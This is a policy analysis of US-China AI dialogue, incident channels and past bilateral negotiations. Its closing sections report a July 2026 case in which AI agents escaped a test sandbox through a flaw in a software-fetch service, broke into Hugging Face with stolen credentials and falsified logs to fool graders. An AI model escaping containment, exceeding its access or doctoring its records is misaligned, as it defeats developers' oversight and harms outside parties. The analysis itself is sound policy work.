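Biden and Xi held the last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China included the same points in its own account, so both governments made the commitment in writing, although neither signed anything.

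The United States proposed the idea, having promised in 2022, along with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same, and American officials then pressed China for months. Little is public about the negotiations, so it is hard to tell what persuaded Beijing. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing a later agreement. Those talks may have helped, but Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had their own channel, and Xi made the final decision. The agreement did not come from the official arms control talks, which China had suspended in July.

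The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was easy to make, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide. The statement still lets both use AI to detect an incoming attack, suggest targets or advise the leader who decides, and a false alarm from such a system could be as dangerous as letting a machine decide. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to see what the software does. The statement was valuable mainly as a precedent, because China had usually refused to discuss its nuclear weapons with the United States.

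### From Beijing to New York

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, ranked coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, as aisafetychina noted. But the leaders did not announce who would lead the talks or when they would begin, and the two governments did not formally set up a dialogue until September.

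By then AI had become a source of conflict. Bessent had warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. He had also told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared risks.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for several hours of talks on trade, investment and AI. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* has the fullest account. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. He wanted them to agree on "common goals and common threats", and argued that the two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other. He said they would call the new channel the "US-China AI dialogue", a name the American side used for less than a week.

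China disclosed much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade talks in some detail but, despite its headline, has only one short sentence on AI. On 24 September the commerce ministry's spokesman said that He and Bessent, who lead for their two countries, had held their first dialogue on AI under the existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. Follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reported. The Geneva meeting, which the foreign ministry had led, was apparently part of a different series.

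### The two texts of September

Xi was in Washington later that week. The White House published its list of results late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
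| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The purpose is the same in both documents, and it is modest. The governments promised to exchange views, but did not list any topics or say how often they would meet.

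The two governments differed more over what to call the technology than over the substance. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump posted that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference is mostly harmless because both governments mean the same technology. It could cause confusion in a more detailed agreement, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, and a rule about those would cover much less than a rule about AI.

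China also held that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI globally. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this position on 28 September when a reporter asked whether talks between the two countries would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* contains his remarks and the most detailed discussion of what the incident channel would need.

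### What would count as an incident

The September texts do not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

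Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's system did this in China, the company would have to notice and tell the US government before Washington could send a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report such incidents. Once a company reported an incident, officials would check it against a threshold agreed with China. Both sides would also need people with the technical knowledge to write and read the message, who, Triolo suggested, could come from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

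Similar accidents have already happened. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, almost 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Falsified logs are a particular problem for an incident channel, because a company can't report a break-in it doesn't know about.

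The other government would also have to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an AI hotline a possible "step in the right direction" for cases like these. But he wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking. An attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident. To be convincing, the sender might have to share technical records it would rather keep secret, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

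Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divided possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel seems better suited to accidents, because a government could use it to report an attack by criminals but would be unlikely to report one of its own. Sisson added that an incident affecting nuclear command systems would have to reach both countries' leaders quickly, so a line between technical offices would not be enough for the worst cases. The military hotlines did connect senior people, but they sometimes would not take the call.

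The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it is.

### The exchange promised for November

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the clearest American description of the dialogue's purpose. He said the two countries would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had mentioned testing in its September text.

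Before a model is released, developers and government testers check whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Specialists from the two countries could compare how they design such tests without giving each other access to their models. This would resemble the 2009 exchange on online copyright but be more sensitive, because a good test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and the results show how capable a country's models are.

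It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. When the White House published its text, The Korea Times thought the reference to November meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent also said that meeting would advance the dialogue. The two sides met their deadline on 19 November if a conversation between the presidents counts as the exchange.

Some signs suggest that the two governments planned a separate session. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, and that their teams were working out the agenda and who would attend. It seems to be the only outlet to give that date. On 24 November, five days after the leaders had met, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, though it may have been repeating the September announcement. Neither government appears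 to have publicly confirmed that a session took place on the 27th. The officials may have met quietly, as trade negotiators often do, or postponed the meeting.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese account also recorded a pledge to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, carried by The Straits Times.

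The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding about AI in war. He described it in three ways during the interview, as quoted by Reuters:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

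These would be quite different rules. If an officer sent out a hundred drones and each chose and attacked its own target, that would break the rule about any military decision but satisfy the rule about launching an operation, because a human gave the order to begin. Whether it would break the third rule depends on what counts as a major action. Negotiators could spend months on these differences, but Bessent was speaking live on television, so it would be unwise to read much into his exact words.

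Bessent is the only source for the understanding on human control of military AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes it. Xi's published remark about human control fits with Bessent's account, but it is about AI in general, and China has said similar things for years. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but both governments put it in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

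A strict version of the understanding would require both militaries to give something up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He supports the understanding because he fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Neither military is known to have changed a plan because of what the presidents said in Shenzhen.

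### Neither side wants to slow down

Trump went into the September summit opposed to any measure to slow AI. Weeks earlier, he had asked American companies not to slow their work. He wrote that he expected AI to be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* contrasted Trump's stance with Xi's more cautious tone.

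Trump was probably right about China on the question of speed. When some leaders of American technology companies called for pacing AI development for safety, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed this as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported. Xi's calls for human control are about how people manage AI and do not include developing it more slowly. China also has reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by Americans, since a pause would leave the United States ahead.

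The American argument reaches the same conclusion by opposite reasoning. Bessent said in the CNBC interview that the United States was ahead and had to stay there. He blamed Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to continue their work. By this logic, the more dangerous AI becomes, the faster they should develop it. Chan thinks the American lead also makes talks easier, because Trump's confidence in it "gives him more leeway" to approve them.

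Trump's language softened in November. In Shenzhen he rejected "globalist regulation" of AI, but the day after the meeting there he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". According to Frudd, he also told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on these together, though not if regulation was "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". These statements are compatible if he means a few rules that the two countries choose for themselves. He has not said what the rules would be, and China has not published any.

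### Chips and copied models

In New York the two sides kept American export controls off the agenda for their talks on AI, according to Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. China had made the controls a main complaint in Geneva, and leaving them out probably made it easier to agree on a dialogue. China could still raise them with the same people in the trade part of the meeting.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, and the new rules were meant to stop this. The best American chip that China can still buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own chip industry.

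China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the summit and received Trump with unusual warmth. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further controls, because officials in Beijing saw that divisions within his administration were driving the controls. This may explain why China did not cancel the AI talks in response, although it has cancelled military and climate talks in the past. However, Bloomberg reported that Bessent's Treasury had helped draft the new rules. If so, Bessent is helping to restrict China's AI industry while serving as He Lifeng's counterpart on AI safety.

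The other quarrel is over distillation, which means training an AI model on a stronger model's answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Developers commonly do it with their own models, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. China rejected such accusations as groundless and promised to retaliate if Washington took action against its AI companies. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique when Americans raised it in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation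 was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The distillation claims are hard for outsiders to verify because the evidence is mostly in American companies' records of who asked their models what. If American officials believe that Chinese companies are copying these models, they will be reluctant to describe the models' abilities or weaknesses in detail during safety talks. And if they tried to treat distillation as an "incident", China could reasonably conclude that the channel was being used to accuse it.

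### AI in the hands of trade negotiators

Bessent was a hedge fund manager before he joined the government, and He Lifeng made his career in local government and economic planning. They and their trade teams may not know enough about AI to discuss how models fail, or to notice when the other side evades a question. The problem is worse on the American side because the government put its AI testing institute in the Commerce Department in 2023, and Commerce does not lead the dialogue. Bessent's proposal to compare testing methods would require the specialists who run the tests.

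The leads need the authority to give orders to the experts' ministries, but they don't need to be experts themselves. He Lifeng, a vice premier who used to run China's planning agency, is better placed to do this than Yang Tao was in Geneva. Yang's delegation included the relevant agencies, but there was still no second round. The opening discussion should also be fairly simple. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic early goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home, and Sisson thought that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later work.

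This seems right for the first few meetings, if the leads then hand the work to specialists. So far they have not publicly named any. After Bessent and He met in New York, the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang said a working group would continue discussions the next day, according to The Business Times. It is unclear whether that group was meant to deal with AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said on television that he wanted to talk to China about avoiding shared risks, and his office could provide some of the specialists.

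Placing AI under the trade talks also means that either side could hold back on AI to gain something on trade, a drawback that more expertise would not fix. The negotiators leading the AI dialogue also have to settle tariffs, soybeans and rare earths by 10 January 2027. The arrangement does give the AI dialogue an unusually persistent pair of leads, since the same few trade negotiators met again within weeks each time their truce broke down in 2025.

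## What the productive channels had in common

Much of the advice on negotiating with China comes from studying successes. Brookings' 2025 paper *Why should America negotiate with China?* reviews the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations and lists four ingredients of progress: backing from both leaders, knowledge of each other's specific aims, clear benefits for both countries, and negotiators with real authority. The paper finds most or all of them wherever talks made progress, but they might have been just as common where talks failed.

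The table rates the conditions behind the best result from each of the seven cases. "Pressure or reward" means China stood to lose something by refusing or gain something by agreeing. "Visible conduct" means outsiders could see whether a government was keeping its word. A result counts as protected if disputes over other subjects did not interrupt the work.

| Case and best result | Highest level reached | Leaders' backing | Overlap of interests | Pressure or reward | Narrow scope | Visible conduct | Protected from other disputes |
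|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade dialogues to 2016: online copyright rule | Carried out | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade talks since 2017: controls on all fentanyl drugs | Changed behaviour | Yes | Partly | Pressure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Climate: cuts in HFC gases | Changed behaviour | Yes | Yes | Reward | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Hacking: promise on commercial theft | Changed behaviour for a time | Yes | Little | Pressure | Yes | Partly | No |
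| Military: rules for encounters | Carried out in part | Yes | Partly | Little | Yes | Partly | No |
| Nuclear: uranium removed from Africa | Changed behaviour | Partly | Yes | Reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI: human control of nuclear weapons | Commitment written | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The copyright rule may deserve the top level, since the talks probably influenced its content. The AI promise cannot rate higher because no outsider can check it, so its low rating partly reflects a lack of information. The AI incident channel, which was not yet working in mid-November, would not rate higher either.

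Most of the cases also include failures, which make the best comparisons. If China kept one promise and broke another in the same channel during the same years, the general state of relations can't explain the difference.

### Reaching a promise

Leaders matter most when a promise goes against settled policy. Xi Jinping himself had to accept the American distinction between commercial and security espionage, and to let the Montreal Protocol cover HFCs. The copyright rule and the uranium removal needed less attention from leaders. The fuel was removed from the last African reactor in December 2018, when both presidents were busy with tariffs.

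But leaders also backed many failures. Donald Trump and Xi personally launched the four dialogues of 2017, which soon lapsed. On the 2015 visit that produced the hacking agreement, Xi also pledged at the White House not to militarise China's outposts in the South China Sea. Brookings notes that analysts often cite this as a broken promise.

Good relations between negotiators have a similar record. CSIS's *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* claims that officials with real authority who had taken time to get to know each other handled every major issue that the two countries negotiated effectively in the past 45 years. It gives the recent example of Robert Lighthizer and Liu He, who negotiated the Phase One trade agreement during Trump's first term. Their relationship may have helped them finish the text, but the purchase targets were still unrealistic.

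Pressure produced some promises that ordinary discussion had not. China accepted the hacking agreement under threat of sanctions, and during a tariff war it promised to control fentanyl. Sarah Beran, a former US diplomat who worked on China under Trump and Joe Biden, says in *Reflections on a Rocky Decade* (2026) that "introducing friction is often the only way to effect change".

She also describes how pressure can fail. In her view, the Trump administration expected China to decide on economic grounds whether to give in to tariffs, but Beijing decided on political grounds because it needed to show it would not back down. In 2015 Xi could make his promise as an equal, on a state visit, and the text bound both countries. In 2025 giving in would have looked like surrender, and China had rare earths to retaliate with.

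Every result in the table is narrow, but so were many failures, including the repeated promise not to force companies to hand over technology. Early critics of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue blamed its size. About 200 American officials went to Beijing in May 2010 and came back with a list of 26 outcomes, which led Project 2049 Institute's *The Not-so Strategic Dialogue* (2010) to propose the maxim "the bigger the delegation, the smaller the results". The Diplomat's *Declining Utility* (2014) later urged both countries to rethink the format before it lost all value.

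A promise probably does need to be narrow, but it can come out of a broad channel. Susan Thornton, a former US diplomat who worked on the dialogue, gives an example of why size could help in The China Project's *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED*. American officials wanted to discuss a conservation area in the Antarctic Ocean and could not work out why China would not talk to them. They learned that the Chinese coast guard had a say in the decision. Because the dialogue included the coast guard, the Americans got a meeting and eventually made progress.

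### Keeping it

Overlapping interests distinguish kept promises from broken ones better than any other condition. China's highest court published the copyright rule, while officials elsewhere kept demanding technology. Under Phase One, China opened its fund management industry, which it had already planned to do, but missed the purchase targets. It took back the uranium from Africa but would not discuss the size of its own arsenal.

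The hacking agreement is the main exception, because China seems to have limited its hacking for a time despite having little interest of its own in doing so.

This condition has two problems. First, it is easy to find an interest after a government has kept its promise. In 2012 most observers would have thought it was in China's interest to keep HFCs out of the Montreal Protocol, because China had opposed including them for three years. Second, the promises China is most likely to keep are often the ones that matter least, because it wanted to act anyway.

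The best results, such as the uranium removal, came where both countries wanted something that neither could easily get alone. CSIS found the same pattern in the Cold War campaign against smallpox. The Soviet Union kept importing cases from India and Pakistan, and the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. Both would benefit from eradicating the disease, so they worked together even during the Vietnam War.

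Visibility did less to ensure compliance than one might expect. China's purchases under the Phase One deal were easy to track, and China still missed the targets. Visibility helps mainly by letting the other side respond to a breach, and Washington took years to open an investigation into the shortfall. Hidden breaches, such as private demands for technology, are harder to deal with because the other side may not know when to respond.

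A threat is also harder to sustain than a reward. Washington had to stay willing to impose sanctions over hacking, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund gave China a continuing reason to take part.

Beran also advises insisting on a written text. That makes a breach easier to identify, though the technology pledge had been put in writing many times.

### Keeping the channel open

China has kept some commitments after the channels that produced them closed. It stopped cooperating with the United States on drugs in August 2022 but kept its 2019 controls on fentanyl. In 2025 it set a climate target covering all greenhouse gases, as promised, although official climate talks had ended. However, dangerous intercepts of American aircraft were already increasing in late 2021, even though the main military channels were open.

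Channels last longer when closing them would hurt the angry side. After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled military talks but went ahead with the agreement on inspecting auditors, which kept its companies listed in New York. Brookings suggests asking China to promise that it will not treat a new nuclear risk channel "like a light switch". Such a promise would be hard to enforce, since China would lose very little by refusing a call.

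Secrecy can help too. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, regularly met his Chinese counterparts in third countries. According to Brookings, the meetings were mostly meant to prevent miscalculation, not to produce results to announce, so neither government had to defend them with a list of achievements. Beran recommends quiet channels like this, but she also thinks leaders need good publicity to keep meeting. A government can have both if it keeps the quiet channel separate from the summits.

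None of these features prevents a channel from being dropped after an American election. Late in Barack Obama's presidency, the two countries had roughly 100 active channels, by Brookings' count, on subjects from nuclear weapons to disability rights. By the end of Trump's first term, little regular contact remained beyond the embassies and occasional military talks. China tends to suspend channels and later reopen them, while the United States is more likely to abandon them when a new president takes office.

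Close contact between presidents may also weaken lower-level channels. According to Beran, Beijing used to build support in Washington from the bottom up through dialogues, but has learned that it gets a better hearing by taking issues straight to Trump.

### Did the talks help China stall?

The officials who dismantled the dialogues during Trump's first term thought the talks were worse than useless. According to Brookings, they did not want Americans to be "suckers" led along in endless negotiations, and they thought senior meetings gave the Chinese Communist Party legitimacy it did not deserve. They also believed they already understood China's ambitions, so they expected to learn little from more talks.

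The Biden administration restored many channels but kept part of this criticism. In its 2021 report to Congress, USTR wrote that high-level dialogues with China had achieved only "isolated, incremental progress" and that China had repeatedly failed to carry out its broader commitments.

The technology pledge is the critics' best evidence, because China could keep renewing it while the practice it was meant to end continued. But the delay only mattered if Washington could have used the time better. Tariffs did not win the larger economic reforms either, so perhaps nothing Washington did would have won them.

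A related criticism is that wanting cooperation makes Washington hold back. According to CSIS, some analysts fear that China uses American interest in its help to win concessions on other subjects. Washington's reported decision in 2025 to drop sanctions over hacking fits that concern, although China's control of rare earths probably influenced the decision more than any American desire for dialogue.

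### Dialogue as an investment

Former officials who defend the dialogues point to the contacts and knowledge gained from them, as well as the commitments. Rorry Daniels, who worked on the 2021 audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, told The China Project that American officials used contacts they had made there to deal with unrelated crises. The officials also learned that they had misunderstood some disputes. In talks about increasing air traffic, for example, the obstacles on the Chinese side were not the ones the Americans had assumed.

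The audit is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Six researchers took about 150 outcomes each, looked for commitments they could measure, and searched public sources to see whether the two governments had kept them. They found no data for some. Thornton, who oversaw the project, concluded that "China follows through on its commitments", according to the National Committee on American Foreign Policy. But her colleague Daniel Jasper acknowledged that their method could show correlation, not causation.

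Jasper answers the objection that China would have acted anyway by arguing that American officials at least helped shape what it did. The copyright rule supports him. He also argues that China moved away from American interests after the dialogue ended, which suggests the talks had been useful. Yet he credits the dialogue with momentum behind a stronger competition regulator that China created after 2016. Almost any outcome would support his case if later progress counts as evidence of the dialogue's lasting influence and later decline counts as evidence of the harm from ending it.

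Disease control is a better example. American and Chinese health officials had worked together since the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, and at one point the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had up to ten American staff in Beijing and perhaps 50 local ones. When Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, the United States contributed expertise and China helped set up containment centres. By the time COVID-19 spread in 2020, most official channels had closed, and the two governments blamed each other. The comparison is still imperfect because Ebola broke out far from both countries, whereas COVID-19 was first detected in China, which gave Beijing much more reason to be secretive.

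Defenders' memories also need checking. China published a national climate change programme, under that name, in June 2007. Yet a participant told The Diplomat (2016) that an energy and environment programme created in 2007 and 2008 had started a long-term conversation when China's government would not officially say "climate change" in public. The energy and environment programme may well still have prepared the way for the later climate talks.

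### Dialogue as a result of better relations

Another possibility is that channels mostly follow the general state of relations. CSIS found that the political climate strongly affects how much cooperation is possible, even among scientists and charities. It thinks official diplomacy can now at best soften shocks, not remove the causes of friction. Beran, who favours diplomacy, says relations have declined almost without interruption over the past decade. She thinks the Pelosi visit and the Chinese balloon brought both governments "to their senses". If she is right, fear of war reopened the channels in 2023.

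The largest recent interview study is more favourable to dialogue. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials and concluded that restored channels improved crisis management and helped renew Chinese cooperation on fentanyl. They also concluded that competition would have been more dangerous without these channels. They warn that the officials may have exaggerated their own achievements, and that the study's method limits what it can show about Beijing's reasons.

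These accounts are compatible, because fear may lead governments to reopen a channel that then proves useful. The state of relations explains quite well when officials meet, but it explains much less of what they achieve, since the uranium removal and the agreement on auditors both went ahead when relations were bad.

### The Chinese view: respect first

Chinese officials usually put the political relationship before particular results. In August 2026, Liu Haixing, head of the Communist Party's International Department, told a meeting of officials and scholars that the two countries should uphold "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation", according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026). He repeated these principles in November. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi have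 adopted a similar formula, "respect, fairness and reciprocity". This formula gives something to both sides, because Washington has long complained that trade with China is neither fair nor reciprocal. China's foreign ministry has also applied it to the new AI dialogue, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

China's concern for respect has had practical effects. American sanctions on a Chinese defence minister held up talks, and the two governments failed to revive their laboratory exchange because Washington would not call the earlier work "beneficial". CSIS notes that American leaders once offered Beijing ceremony in return for substance but became reluctant to do so. Brookings writes that Beijing "craves respect" and will accept only deals it can present as a win.

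The first Trump administration rejected the Chinese approach outright. By 2020 its policy was to demand results and refuse Chinese conditions about the atmosphere for talks. Suspicion of these conditions is reasonable, because China decides whether it has received enough respect and can cancel a meeting if it decides it has not.

China does not always need good relations to negotiate. It made its promises on hacking and fentanyl when relations were tense, and it negotiated repeatedly during the tariff fight of 2025. Respect seems to affect whether China will meet and how it presents a concession, but when the stakes are high enough, it bargains even without it. Washington used both pressure and respect to get the 2015 hacking agreement, threatening sanctions while offering Xi a state visit that he wanted to go well.

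### What seven cases cannot prove

Six conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but there are only seven cases. The cases also overlap. Obama and Xi's meeting in September 2015 produced results on climate, hacking and military aircraft, so one visit improves the record in three cases. The Pelosi visit damaged several channels at once. Treating the cases as independent tests would make any pattern look stronger than it is.

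The cases here were chosen because they are well known, so they over-represent channels that led to a public agreement or quarrel. Omitted cases include a success, cooperation on Ebola, and a failure, American efforts on human rights in China, which Brookings calls "decades-long and unsatisfying". Many of the roughly 100 channels of the Obama years left little public record.

Most of the witnesses are American, and many know each other. Thornton oversaw an audit of a dialogue she had worked on. Carnegie's acknowledgements thank Beran, Sullivan and Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at the 2024 AI talks. Their experience is valuable, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Chinese participants have published much less about why their government kept or broke its promises.

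A better test would start with every channel that existed in a given year, rate the conditions before looking up the results, and include Chinese documents and interviews. The 2021 audit is a starting point because its data are public and open to additions. But it covers only one dialogue, and its list of outcomes ends in 2016.

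## Whether such channels could carry limits on advanced AI

The United States and China could make four kinds of agreement about AI, each more demanding than the last. They could exchange methods for testing models, warn each other about incidents, declare rules for how they will use AI, or limit what developers may build and check that both sides comply. The Super Intelligence Dialogue and its incident channel nominally cover the first two. The presidents' statements about human control of weapons belong to the third. Neither government has proposed the fourth.

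### Four degrees of agreement

The table shows how far the six conditions from the comparison of past channels held for each kind of agreement in early December 2026.

| | Exchanging testing methods | Notifying incidents | Declaring rules of use | Verified limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' backing | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overlap of interests | Yes | Yes, for accidents | Partly | Partly |
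| Pressure or reward | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Narrow scope | Yes | Not yet | Only for nuclear weapons | Depends on the limit |
| Visible conduct | Partly | Partly | No | Only with inspections |
| Protected from other disputes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Closest past case | Exchange between weapons laboratories | Defence telephone link | 2015 promise on hacking | Attempts to discuss nuclear numbers |

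An exchange of testing methods would be the easiest channel to start, because each side can decide item by item what to show. The US testing institute has a possible counterpart in the new China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes as a pivotal development for the country's handling of advanced AI. The laboratory exchange of the 1990s was useful until Americans began to suspect the visitors of spying. AI specialists would face that suspicion from the start, because the US government already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

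The problem with the defence link was that calls went unanswered, but with AI incident notices it may be that governments don't send them. A defence minister who asks for a call usually wants something from the other side, while a government reporting an AI accident has to admit that one of its own companies lost control of its software.

Rules on how AI may be used are even harder to verify than the hacking promise. Security companies could find break-ins on their customers' computers, but no outsider can see what software a general consults before giving an order.

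Verified limits on advanced AI look most like nuclear arms control, where China has refused for decades to accept a ceiling on its arsenal while it is behind. With AI, the country that is ahead doesn't want a ceiling either.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in have counted?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the incident channel because much about it is public. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tests of whether a model can turn a known software bug into a working attack. It switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only internet access was through an internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got out, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen passwords or keys, among other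 things.

Whether the break-in would require notification depends on how the two governments define an incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, and the break-in plainly meets that test. It probably fails Kyle Chan's test of serious physical or economic harm. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a system for incidents that threaten national security, and it is arguable whether the break-in did.

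American law is not much clearer. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and their definitions of the term are identical. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They conclude that the break-in arguably did not qualify.

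They wrote in July. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had falsified their logs to fool the software that graded them. That finding makes deception much easier to show, but the requirement about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes this kind of test, but the exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

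### Who knew in time

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack peaks; Hugging Face detects it and shuts it down |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
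| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

The earliest Washington could have told Beijing what had happened was therefore 20 July, a week after the attack ended and a day before it became public. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so American officials could have warned Beijing about an unknown attacker sooner. An even earlier warning was possible in principle, because OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

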